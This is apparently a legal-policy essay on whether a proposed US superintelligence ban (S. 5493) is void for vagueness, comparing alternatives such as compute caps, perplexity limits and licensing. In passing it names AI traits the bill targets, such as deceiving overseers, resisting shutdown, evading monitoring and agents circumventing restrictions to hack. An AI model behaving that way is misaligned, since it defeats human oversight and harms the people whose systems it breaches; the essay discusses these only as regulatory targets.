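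The phrase "could lead to", in the bill's definition of a precursor characteristic, has both faults. A judge would have to imagine how a trait such as deception might lead to superintelligence, although nobody has seen this happen. The judge would also have to decide how likely that outcome must be for the definition to apply. "Could" is arguably worse than "serious potential risk", since it has no word like "serious" to exclude remote possibilities. The six listed traits also differ from one another at least as much as burglary and extortion do.

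The phrase "could lead to" matters to the vagueness argument only if the bill's list of six traits is incomplete. In *Johnson*, the Court left the four listed crimes alone and struck down only the clause that let judges add to them. If S. 5493 bans exactly six traits, Congress has already decided that each could lead to superintelligence, and a jury doesn't have to. The phrase would then explain the list without defining any crime. But if the six are only examples, a prosecutor could charge someone over a seventh trait, and the bill would be very hard to distinguish from the clause struck down in *Johnson*.

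*Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018) extended the decision to immigration law and explained its limits. The government wanted to deport James Dimaya, a lawful permanent resident from the Philippines, because of two burglary convictions. The relevant statute covered any felony that "by its nature" involved a substantial risk of physical force. The Court held the provision void because judges again had to imagine an ordinary case of the crime.

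Justice Elena Kagan's opinion preserved the many laws that require a jury to judge the risk of a defendant's actual conduct. A jury can decide whether a particular driver created a substantial risk by racing through a town, because it has evidence about the speed, the weather and the people nearby. The prosecution in an AI case would likewise present evidence about an actual model. *Johnson* and *Dimaya* therefore support a much weaker challenge to the individual traits than to the phrase "could lead to".

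### When a missing measure makes a law vague

There is good evidence for premise 2. The North Dakota Legislative Council noted in July 2026 that experts disagree about whether anyone has achieved even AGI, a disagreement that surfaced in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. Experts who cannot agree on whether a machine has equalled people will also struggle to agree on whether one has surpassed them.

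A law is not vague merely because a violation is hard to prove. The Supreme Court explained in *United States v. Williams* (2008), a case about offers of child pornography, that a law is vague when it is unclear what the prosecution has to prove. Several of the measurement problems in S. 5493 are problems of proof. For example, it is very hard to test whether a model can hide its abilities from its developer, but it is fairly clear what the question means.

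The law also tolerates a good deal of imprecision. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* quotes the natural reply to critics, that the legal system uses fuzzy definitions all the time. The essay answers that society can absorb a mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but not a mistake about AI that could end civilisation. This supports a precise ban that companies can't evade, but it does not help a defendant, because due process protects people from wrongful punishment and a civilisation-ending mistake would come from punishing too few developers.

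The Supreme Court accepted imprecision in a criminal law in *Nash v. United States* (1913). The Sherman Act makes unreasonable restraints of trade a crime, and executives in the turpentine trade argued that nobody could know in advance what was unreasonable. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes replied that the law is full of cases where "a man's fate depends on his estimating rightly" some matter of degree. The Act's maximum prison term is now ten years.

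The closest modern parallel is the federal law on drug analogues. Chemists used to escape drug laws by slightly altering a banned molecule. In 1986, Congress responded by covering any substance whose chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a tightly restricted drug, if it also has a similar effect or the seller claims it does. The law applies only to substances intended for human consumption. It gives no percentage or formula for similarity, and chemists regularly disagree in court about whether two substances are similar enough.

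Courts have nevertheless upheld this standard many times. One exception was *United States v. Forbes* (1992), in which a federal judge in Colorado found it too vague for one drug, partly because scientists could not agree whether the structures were similar. Appeals courts have kept rejecting broader challenges, including after *Johnson*.

The uncertainty in S. 5493's human-comparison test is closer to that in *Connally* than to that in the drug cases, although the bill's supporters could fairly say that "exceeds human performance" is no less precise than "substantially similar". The test does not specify which humans to use, so two honest experts might agree on every test result and still give opposite answers. In a drug case, the law identifies the drugs that can serve as the comparison, and an expert can draw both molecules and point to the atoms that differ.

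### Why businesses and knowing offenders get less protection

In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court explained when courts tolerate more vagueness in a law. An Illinois village required shops to get a licence before selling items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. A shop called The Flipside, which displayed pipes near magazines about drugs, challenged the ordinance before the village had enforced it against the shop. The Court upheld the ordinance.

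The Court said economic regulation can be less precise because businesses can plan ahead, consult lawyers and ask officials what a rule means. It also accepted more vagueness in civil laws than in criminal ones, and more in laws that punish only people who know what they are doing. Laws that threaten constitutional rights such as free speech must be more precise.

Frontier AI companies are well placed to plan ahead and take advice, so this reasoning helps the bill, but only to a limited extent. The penalty in *Hoffman Estates* was a fine of $10 to $500, while violators of the AI bill could face twenty years in prison. *Connally* also concerned business regulation, and the Oklahoma law still failed. In *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921), the Court struck down a federal ban on charging an "unjust or unreasonable" price for necessities. The doctoral student who automates experiments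 is hardly a business and may not have a lawyer to ask.

The drug analogue law also shows how a state-of-mind requirement can help a statute survive a vagueness challenge. Stephen McFadden sold stimulants known as "bath salts" to a video shop in Virginia. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government must prove a seller knew that the substance was illegal under the drug laws, or knew the features that made it an analogue. McFadden had argued that the statute might otherwise be vague. The Court replied that requiring knowledge eases this concern and limits prosecutors' discretion.

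S. 5493 reportedly requires only recklessness, so it offers less of this protection. Neither requirement can fully fix an unclear definition, because knowledge and recklessness both have to concern some particular fact. A developer can know that a model can copy itself to another computer, but it is much harder to say what a developer would have to know, or consciously risk, when the test is whether models "exceed" unspecified humans in an unspecified set of tasks.

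### Whether existing models make the law arbitrary

Premise 3 may well be true, at least of some traits, but premise 4 does not follow from it without premise 2. Suppose a state sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour on a road where nearly everyone drives at 65. The police can stop almost any driver they like, which is a serious practical problem. But the limit is still clear, so a driver who gets a ticket cannot say that the law was vague.

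A ban on every language model ever made would be extremely broad but quite precise. Breadth becomes a vagueness problem when nobody believes the law is meant to apply to everything it literally covers, because officials must then decide what it actually prohibits. That was true of the vagrancy ordinance in *Papachristou*, and it is arguably true of a ban on any system that can deceive humans. The sponsors cannot want to ban poker programs, so a prosecutor would have to decide which deceptive systems Congress had in mind.

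### Clear cases and partial repairs

Someone whose conduct a law clearly covers cannot object that the law might be unclear for somebody else. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), a human rights group wanted to teach Kurdish and Tamil organisations, which the United States had classed as terrorist, how to use international law peacefully. Federal law forbade giving such organisations "training" or "expert advice or assistance". The plaintiffs argued that these terms were vague, but the Supreme Court held that they plainly covered most of what the plaintiffs planned to do.

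If the government's first case under S. 5493 were against a company whose agents had evaded the company's restrictions and broken into a stranger's computers, the company could hardly claim it didn't know the hacking trait might apply. Prosecutors would have good reason to start with such a case, because an early victory would make later vagueness challenges harder.

*Johnson* slightly weakens the reply. The Court said in that case that a vague provision is not constitutional "merely because there is some conduct that clearly falls within" it. A machine that outperformed every specialist in every science would clearly count as superintelligence, but that would not automatically make the human-comparison test constitutional. Still, most lower courts have continued to ask first whether a law is vague as applied to the actual defendant, especially where the jury judges real conduct.

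Judges also prefer to narrow an unclear law rather than strike it down when they reasonably can. Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of Enron, argued that a ban on depriving people of "honest services" was unconstitutionally vague. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Court upheld the ban but limited it to bribes and kickbacks, which lower courts had always treated as its core. A court could similarly limit the human-comparison test to systems that beat the best people in each field. But *Skilling* relied on decades of earlier decisions, and a court interpreting S. 5493 would have none to draw on. It might decide that Congress should choose whether the test refers to the median person, professionals or champions.

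Even if premise 4 succeeds, a court would probably strike down only one clause, not the whole bill. The rest of the Armed Career Criminal Act stayed in force after *Johnson*. A judge who found the deception trait void could likewise leave the other five traits, the pause and the new department in force, unless Congress would not have wanted them without it.

### Could the new department supply the missing detail?

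The Department of Artificial Intelligence might publish tests for each trait, with passing scores and a list of approved methods, which would give developers much better notice of what the law prohibits. Congress may let an agency fill in the details of a crime, but the Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, so there are limits on how much it can delegate.

The leading criminal case on delegation is *Touby v. United States* (1991). Daniel and Lyrissa Touby had made a stimulant called Euphoria, which the Drug Enforcement Administration had temporarily banned under a power that Congress gave to the Attorney General. The Supreme Court upheld their convictions because Congress had allowed temporary bans only where they were necessary to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety", and had required the Attorney General to consider factors such as the pattern of abuse and the risk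 to public health. The Court did not decide whether delegating the power to define crimes requires more guidance than other delegations, because this law gave enough to meet a stricter standard.

Under the ordinary test, Congress need only give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Court kept that test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), over the objections of three justices. A power to set benchmarks for six named traits would probably pass, but a power to ban any further trait that "could lead to" superintelligence would be harder to defend, because that phrase gives an agency little more guidance than it gives a jury.

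Press accounts of S. 5493 do not mention a power for the department to define the banned traits. Without that power, the department's opinion might help developers but could not change what the law prohibits. The bump stock rule failed for this reason. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the statutory definition of a machine gun did not cover rifles with bump stocks, even though the agency had interpreted it that way.

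If the permanent ban took effect at once, like the pause, developers could commit crimes before the department had hired anyone to write the tests, and rules written later cannot give notice to developers who have already acted. The delay could be long. The Institute for Security and Technology points to a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, which four years later still had no settled definition of the incidents companies must report. It also notes that the AI proposal it examined would have a federal centre develop evaluation methods with "the firms being measured". S. 5493 would need the same expertise, most of which is inside the companies it would regulate.

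### Code, research and freedom of speech

Courts demand more precision where a law affects speech, because people who are unsure of the limits tend to keep quiet. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down criminal bans on "indecent" and "patently offensive" material that children might see online. The bans violated the First Amendment, and their vagueness added to the harm because a website owner who risked two years in prison might remove a page about birth control to be safe.

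Whether this stricter approach applies to S. 5493 depends partly on whether writing software is speech. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining it. The State Department treated the program as a weapon that he needed a licence to export. A federal district court held in 1996 that source code, the human-readable form of a program, is speech. A panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed in 1999, but the full court withdrew that decision so that it could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the full court never decided the question.

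Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, won a more lasting ruling. He wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court added that code also performs functions, which the government may have good reasons to regulate. The Second Circuit followed this approach in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). It treated a program that removed copy protection from DVDs as speech, but upheld an order against publishing it because the order targeted what the program did.

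A short program for training a neural network is close to what Junger posted, since another researcher can read it and learn from it. A model's weights are harder to classify as speech because they are billions of numbers that no one can read like a program, and people exchange them mostly to run them. The *Bernstein* panel left open whether the machine-readable form of a program is speech, and weights resemble that form more than source code. Training a model on ten thousand chips looks even more like conduct than sharing weights does.

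On this reasoning, a court would probably treat most prosecutions under S. 5493 as cases about what a system does, and would apply the ordinary vagueness test. It might apply a stricter test if prosecutors used the word "develop" against someone who had only published a paper or source code. A researcher who publishes a new way to automate experiments is clearly engaging in speech, but may also have helped someone else build a banned system. An express exemption for publishing research would remove most of the danger that the law would be applied to speech.

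### Which terms are most exposed

The table ranks the bill's terms by how vulnerable each probably is to a vagueness challenge. The order is a judgement, and the exact wording of several traits could change it.

| Rank | Term | What is unclear | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Could lead to" superintelligence, if the list of traits is open | Which traits count and how likely the result must be | Very high |
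| 2 | Human-comparison test | Which humans, and how to count domains or tasks | High |
| 3 | Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | How much of "the process", and how fast | Fairly high |
| 4 | Deceiving humans | Which deceptions Congress meant | Fairly high |
| 5 | Modifying its own functions | What counts as a function | Medium |
| 6 | "Uplift" for weapons design | How much help is too much | Medium |
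| 7 | Disempowerment test | What chance of success is "sufficient" | Medium |
| 8 | Circumventing restrictions to hack | Whose restrictions matter | Fairly low |
| 9 | Resisting shutdown, if this is the sixth trait | Whether artificial tests count | Low |
| 10 | The threshold of 10^25 operations | Which operations count in later training | Low |

Because of the distinction in *Williams*, the human-comparison test is more open to a vagueness challenge than the disempowerment test. Under the wording that Stan reports, a prosecutor would have to choose the humans and the tasks before starting to prove a case. The disempowerment test is comparatively clear about the fact to be proved, which is whether a system could carry out a plan to take power from humanity, though finding out may be close to impossible. The word "sufficient" leaves some doubt, and a jury would have to imagine events that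 have never happened, much as judges did in *Johnson*. But the jury would be imagining what one particular system could do, with evidence about that system's abilities.

The research trait's place in this ranking could change depending on how a court reads "automate". Full automation is fairly definite, but a broad reading would cover thousands of ordinary programs and leave prosecutors to choose among them. "Greatly accelerate" is a matter of degree, like the terms in *Nash*. Courts have accepted many such terms, though usually ones with a longer history of use.

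Deception is a familiar idea in law, but Roll Call describes the trait as a capacity, which is harder for a jury to judge. In a fraud case, the jury decides whether a particular person deceived a particular buyer about something important, while a jury considering a capacity would have no buyer or specific lie to examine. A court could limit the trait to systems that mislead the people supervising them, but only by adding words that Congress did not write. The court might also worry about speech, since the trait makes software illegal for what it can say.

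"Functions" is unclear because people in the industry use the word for anything from a button on a screen to the purpose of a whole system. "Uplift" is clearer because it is a technical term that AI safety researchers understand, and the Supreme Court accepted in *Connally* that technical terms can be clear enough if the people they govern understand them. However, researchers have not agreed on how much uplift is dangerous.

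The hacking trait resembles conduct already covered by federal law, which has punished access to computers "without authorization" since the 1980s. Courts have disagreed about the limits of that phrase but have not found it void for vagueness. The meaning of resistance to shutdown would be clearer still, because an engineer can observe it.

The computing threshold is safe from a vagueness challenge in ordinary cases because it is a number. A company that trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations could not claim to be confused by it. A hospital that fine-tunes another developer's very large model might have a good argument that the law gave it no notice, but a court could acquit the hospital and leave the threshold in force for everyone else.

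### Choosing whom to prosecute

Attorney General Robert Jackson, later a Supreme Court justice, warned federal prosecutors in 1940 about "picking the man and then searching the law books" for something to charge him with. Suppose five companies have models that do about half of their AI research. An administration that disliked one chief executive could charge that company, leave the other four alone and say it was enforcing the law. Either party could do this, and the fear is plausible. In September 2025, President Trump publicly urged his Attorney General to act against several opponents, including the former FBI director James Comey, and prosecutors charged Comey within days.

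The Constitution forbids selective prosecution based on race, religion or the exercise of rights such as free speech. The best-known successful challenge is *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886). San Francisco required permits for laundries in wooden buildings, refused them to about 200 Chinese owners and granted them to almost everyone else. The Supreme Court freed two Chinese men whom the city had jailed for operating without a permit. Very few claims of selective prosecution have succeeded since.

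One reason is that a defendant must prove both a discriminatory effect and a discriminatory motive. David Wayte refused to register for the draft and wrote to tell the government so. Hundreds of thousands of other men had failed to register, but the government prosecuted only those who reported themselves or whom others had reported. Most of these men were vocal opponents of the draft. In *Wayte v. United States* (1985), the Court upheld this policy because Wayte had not shown that the government singled him out for his protest.

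The evidence of motive is usually in the prosecutors' own files, and *United States v. Armstrong* (1996) made those files hard to get. Defendants facing crack cocaine charges in Los Angeles showed that the defendant was Black in all 24 such cases their public defender's office had closed in 1991. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough to make the government hand over documents, because the defendants first had to produce some evidence that prosecutors could have charged similar people of other races and had not. The Court explained that judges are poorly placed to second-guess how prosecutors use their time and resources, and that doing so delays trials.

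Comey also claimed that his prosecution was selective and vindictive. In November 2025, a judge dismissed the charges because the prosecutor had been unlawfully appointed, and did not rule on that claim.

Vague definitions would make the *Armstrong* requirement even harder to meet. The company in the example would have to show that the other four were in the same position. The government could reply that the company's model accelerated research "greatly" while theirs did so only considerably, and nothing in the reported text would prove the government wrong. Under the computing threshold, by contrast, the company could point to four rivals that had larger training runs but were not prosecuted.

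Vague definitions could also do much of their harm before any trial. Edward Lawson spent two years dealing with the police and was convicted only once. An AI company under investigation for a crime punishable by dissolution might lose customers and investors within weeks, and might be tempted to settle on terms that had little to do with safety. Judges rarely supervise prosecutors at that stage. A clear definition would at least let the company's lawyers tell its investors whether the threat was credible.

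## Other ways to define the offence

S. 5493 defines the offence by what a machine can do, and most of the bill's difficulties follow from that choice. Congress could instead cap the computing power used to develop a model, ban one kind of research, let an agency keep a list of what is banned, cap a quantity that engineers can measure, or require a licence. These options differ in whether a developer can know beforehand that it is about to break the law, whether the rule covers the dangerous case, how easily a company could evade it, and how quickly it will go out of date.

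The bill's human-comparison test gives developers little advance notice of whether a model will be illegal, because nobody can compare a model with people before training it. But the test should remain useful, because a machine that outthinks the best specialists in every field would be as worrying in 2040 as it is now, whatever methods produce it.

Britain does not yet offer wording that US drafters could borrow. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel that would ban superintelligence. The government said a ban was not the right approach. The article does not give the bill's definition of superintelligence. A British backbencher's bill often has no published text until shortly before its main debate, so its title may be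 the only official indication of its scope for months.

### A limit on computing power

S. 5493 uses a computing threshold only for its temporary pause. A draft international agreement, published in 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would use one for its main prohibition. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in S. 5493. It would also ban further training of an existing model if that training used more than 10^23 operations. Countries would have to declare and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and keep track of any group of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s.

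A developer can calculate its training compute before it starts, so it can know in advance whether it will exceed a compute limit. Such a limit is much less reliable for catching dangerous systems, since a small model that designs viruses may stay far below it. It also catches less over time, because better algorithms allow developers to reach the same capabilities with less compute.

If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, as Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024, then a fixed limit C will after t months allow models as capable as those that once needed

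C × 2^(t/8)

Training efficiency improves tenfold in about 27 months, so a country that adopted the 10^24 limit would by then be allowing models as capable as those that needed 10^25 operations on the day it signed. To keep the permitted capability constant, officials would have to halve the limit every eight months. After four years it would be about 1.6 × 10^22 operations, which a university with 32 H100 chips could perform in two weeks.

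The eight-month figure may already understate how fast efficiency is improving. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index combining many benchmarks has risen about 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than before. Some of that speed-up came from larger budgets and more reinforcement learning, so it does not measure efficiency alone. But a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks that gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

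MIRI's researchers saw this problem. To keep the limit effective for longer, their draft would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence, including work on more efficient algorithms. But the ban would then need a definition of dangerous research, which is much harder to write than a numerical limit. An American version would also raise First Amendment issues whenever a scientist published a better method.

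### Banning a procedure: the cloning bills

Congress has come close to making a laboratory procedure a crime before. The House of Representatives passed a Human Cloning Prohibition Act in July 2001, by 265 votes to 162, and a very similar bill in February 2003, by 241 to 155. Both bills defined cloning by its steps and its result. A scientist puts the nucleus of an ordinary body cell, which holds most of the cell's genes, into an egg whose own nucleus has been removed or no longer works. The result must be a living organism "genetically virtually identical" to a person who exists or once existed.

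Anyone who knowingly did this, or tried to, would have faced up to ten years in prison. Anyone who made money from it would also have faced a civil penalty of at least $1 million, or up to twice the gross gain if that was more. The bills expressly left scientists free to use cloning techniques to make DNA, tissues, or animals other than humans.

It would be very hard to break such a law by accident. A biologist who replaces the nucleus of a human egg with one from another cell knows what they are doing, and no one needs to test the result to determine whether the work was legal.

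The Senate passed neither bill. Nearly every senator wanted to stop people from cloning babies, but the House bills also banned cloning embryos for medical research, because both kinds of cloning begin with the same procedure. Sam Brownback of Kansas and Mary Landrieu of Louisiana led support for the full ban. A rival group wanted to punish only people who tried to start a pregnancy with a cloned embryo. It included Dianne Feinstein, Edward Kennedy and Orrin Hatch, a Republican who opposed abortion. Neither side had the 60 votes it needed to end debate, so even a ban on cloning babies never became law.

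A ban on automated AI research could split Congress in much the same way. Agents run experiments for safety teams just as they do for teams building stronger models, so a senator who wanted to allow only the safety work could not separate the two by describing the procedure.

A definition based on a procedure can also go out of date. In 2007 scientists in Japan and Wisconsin turned human skin cells into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells without using an egg, which gave researchers much of what they had hoped to get from cloning. The House definition would not have covered this method, but the gap would have been harmless because the bills' supporters objected to making embryos and the new method made none. In AI, a new method that fell outside the definition would still produce the superintelligence that Congress wanted to stop.

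### Drafting a ban on recursive self-improvement

Casar's "skinny bill" would be a ban of this type. In the November interview that Reason cites, he said recursive self-improvement should not go unabated "until we have better control on the situation". That sounds like a temporary ban, unlike the permanent one in S. 5493. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, planned a similar ban in September. His Human Control Over AI Act would forbid self-improving AI while the federal government has no safeguards in place, with criminal penalties for violations, as Stan (2026) reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*.

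The simplest version of the key sentence might read:

> No person shall use an artificial intelligence system to design or build a more capable artificial intelligence system.

A ban on using AI to help build more capable AI would cover far too much. Suppose an engineer writes a program that tries 5,000 combinations of training settings overnight and keeps the best. The program has helped to build a more capable system, so under a broad definition of AI the engineer has committed an offence. Any developer whose programmers use a coding assistant would also be guilty, and probably all developers now have programmers who do.

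A narrower sentence could concentrate on the loss of human control. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, draws the line there. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". The sentence might then be:

> No person shall knowingly allow an artificial intelligence system to decide how to train or redesign its successor, and to carry out that decision, unless a qualified person has reviewed and approved it.

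"Successor" would mean a system that is to take over some or all of the research work of the one that designed it.

This definition makes the overnight tuning program legal, because the model it tunes will not replace it. A coding agent that writes part of the training code for the next coding agent does have a successor, but its developer stays within the law as long as engineers review the changes. Letting the agent adopt its own changes and start the training run without review would break the law. That seems about right for a leading laboratory, but it is harsh on a student who uses a weak model to repeat the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, in which an agent rewrote its own code. Congress could exempt systems below a computing threshold, though the threshold would go out of date in the way already described.

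Companies could most easily evade this definition by approving changes carelessly. If agents propose 2,000 changes a week and each needs ten minutes of review, the work takes about 333 hours, or about eight people working full time. One engineer who spends ten seconds on each change can approve them all in under six hours. The law could require reviewers to understand what they approve, but a jury would then have to decide how well a reviewer understood a change to a neural network.

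The sentence also does not cover the dangerous case of a company whose engineers honestly review every step but could still end up with a superintelligence. Supporters of a total ban would find this unacceptable, and they would be right that human approval is a safeguard only if the humans can tell a safe change from a dangerous one.

Better records would help to enforce such a law. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures are close to what a prosecutor would need. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), whose evaluators had unusual access, reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible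 interpretations, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. A court could order a company to hand over unredacted files, but the jury would face the same uncertainty about what they meant.

### A list kept by an agency

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 bans most illegal drugs by name. The Attorney General can add a drug to its lists after the health department evaluates it. A Department of Artificial Intelligence could keep a similar list of forbidden models.

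If officials kept a list of banned models, everyone would know what was on it. But a model must exist before an official can add it, so it would be legal to build the first dangerous one. This is a serious weakness in a law against superintelligence, because the system might seize power before officials could ban it. The same gap is tolerable in drug law, because a new drug harms only some of its users before the government reacts.

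Evasion would be easy too, because a short period of extra training can change every parameter in a model without much affecting what it can do. A listed drug has a fixed chemical structure, and drug makers have far fewer ways to change their products, but they have still evaded bans. In March 2011 the Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned five synthetic cannabinoids, the chemicals in products such as Spice, and manufacturers switched to others. After the same thing happened with fentanyl, the agency banned a whole class of related molecules in 2018, and Congress made that ban permanent in 2025.

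The department would soon have to list classes of models as well, but dangerous models share no structure that would identify a class. It would probably have to define classes by test results, for example by banning any model that completes more than 90 per cent of a named set of research tasks. A developer could check a finished model against that threshold but could not reliably predict the score before training.

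Part of the reason is statistical. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* examined five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. The probability that a model gives to the right answer grows fairly smoothly as the model gets bigger. But whether it gets the question right also depends on the probabilities it gives to the particular wrong answers listed, and these change much less predictably.

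### A limit on perplexity

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a measure that developers can predict far better. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that in November 2026 he suggested companies agree on industry-wide limits, using perplexity as a shared metric. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how smart AI may become, with safeguards in place before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI might be a problem, since "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Faisal (2026) adds in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people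 became more capable.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Engineers take N tokens of such text and note the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln p:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and perplexity is e^L. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight options. Lower is better, so a legal limit would be a floor below which no company could go.

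OpenAI wants companies to adopt the limits voluntarily, but Congress could put such a limit into a statute. Engineers can forecast the loss before they train a model and watch it fall during training, so they could stop in time. Better algorithms also would not weaken the limit the way they weaken a limit on compute, because a company that reached the floor with half the usual computation would still have to stop.

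In his reply on 4 December, Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most damaging is that it ignores everything a model learns after the first stage of training. Kaplan's figures, which appear in the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), show that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of ability. The later o3 scored 149, and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) notes that its loss was also about the same as GPT-4o's. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit set between their losses would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

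OpenAI's graph supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz points out that it shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. If Congress had set the limit just below GPT-4's perplexity in 2023, GPT-5.2 might well have been legal. This evidence is tentative, because OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it divides text into tokens and admits that it tested on a small amount of text.

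Kaplan also objects that companies could deliberately worsen their scores with almost no downside. Suppose the floor is 6 and a company's model scores 5.8. The company adds a final step that blends 90% of the model's predictions with 10% blind guessing. The probability of each correct token falls by about a tenth, so perplexity rises to about 6.4 (5.8/0.9). The model's top-ranked next token stays the same, and anyone can delete the extra step later. An auditor would notice something so crude, but other methods would be harder to spot. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, ask what an auditor should do if a company starts training its models to predict several tokens at once, or changes its tokens in some odd way, either of which might be a trick or just good engineering.

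Kaplan still worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to teach models to do things people did not intend. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of simulated tasks and has evidence that faulty tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last two cover much of what S. 5493 tries to describe in its precursor characteristics and are similarly difficult to measure.

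Larsen and colleagues, who work on AI forecasting at the AI Futures Project, accept most of these criticisms but still think the proposal would do good. Their main additional concern is that companies would keep discovering better training methods that they could not use, so a company could catch up very quickly if the limit loosened or the company broke it. They also think it plausible that further training could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. But they argue that a delay is worth having, and that people could tighten the standard as they caught companies gaming it.

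That last argument works better for an agreement among companies than for a crime. Companies could revise an agreement in weeks, but Congress rarely amends a criminal statute that fast. Pachocki's proposal also lacks a judge for disputes, and Larsen and colleagues support it only if a reasonable third party fills that role. If a company changed its tokens for a good reason, its engineers would need to know at once whether they had committed a felony.

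### A licence

S. 5493 already has much of a licensing system, since it provides for charters and for reviews of plans and finished models. Congress could keep these provisions, drop the permanent ban on systems with listed traits, and reserve prison for people who build advanced AI without a charter or lie to the department.

A developer would nearly always know whether it had a charter and whether it was telling the truth. Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is already punishable by up to five years in prison, and prosecutors have used laws against deceiving regulators in a quite similar case. Volkswagen sold nearly 600,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they were running. In 2017 a judge sentenced Oliver Schmidt, a manager who had helped to mislead regulators, to seven years in prison.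 The prosecutors did not have to prove how dangerous the exhaust was. Similarly, an executive who hid a model's hacking ability from the department could go to prison without a jury having to decide whether the model was a superintelligence.

Congress would still have to specify who needs a licence, and the obvious trigger is a computing threshold. The threshold would become less effective as algorithms improved, unless the department could lower it. But mistakes would be less serious than under a permanent ban, because a hospital that accidentally exceeded the threshold could apply for a charter, whereas the owner of a banned model can only destroy it.

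The department would make the hard judgements about danger and could revise them when new evidence arrived. Congress could forbid the department to approve any system it found capable of disempowering humanity. That would keep most of the sponsors' permanent ban, but a regulator would make the decision instead of a jury, and would make it before release and possibly before training. The regulator might be wrong, or might come to depend on the companies it supervises. Larger companies would also find it easier to pay for the paperwork.

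Congress could begin cautiously with the approach in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, which would require tests of advanced systems for signs of scheming, loss of control, and threats to critical infrastructure, and a detailed recommendation for permanent oversight within 360 days. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* praises the bill for giving the government "much-needed situational awareness". Congress could then base its licensing rules on evidence. But the testing stage would not stop anyone from building a dangerous model, and at the present pace AI could advance a lot in a year.

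### Repairing the present text

Congress could also keep the bill's definitions but add a safe harbour, a rule that protects anyone who takes certain steps to comply. For example, a company might commit no offence if it ran the department's approved tests, reported a banned trait within ten days, isolated the system and stopped using it.

The Justice Department has long had a similar leniency policy for price-fixing cartels, under which the first member to confess can escape prosecution. After the department made the terms more generous and more certain in 1993, applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Cartel members hurry to confess before their partners do. An AI laboratory usually has no partners, so its incentive to confess would be slightly weaker, but its employees might report it, which would give the company some reason to confess first.

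With an advance ruling, a company could learn whether a plan is legal before acting on it. Under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which bans bribing foreign officials, the Justice Department has 30 days to answer such a question. A favourable answer creates a presumption that the company obeyed the law, though prosecutors can rebut it. The procedure has produced only several dozen published opinions in more than forty years, probably because few companies want to draw a prosecutor's attention to a doubtful deal. AI companies might be keener to ask, because they would have no settled case law to consult.

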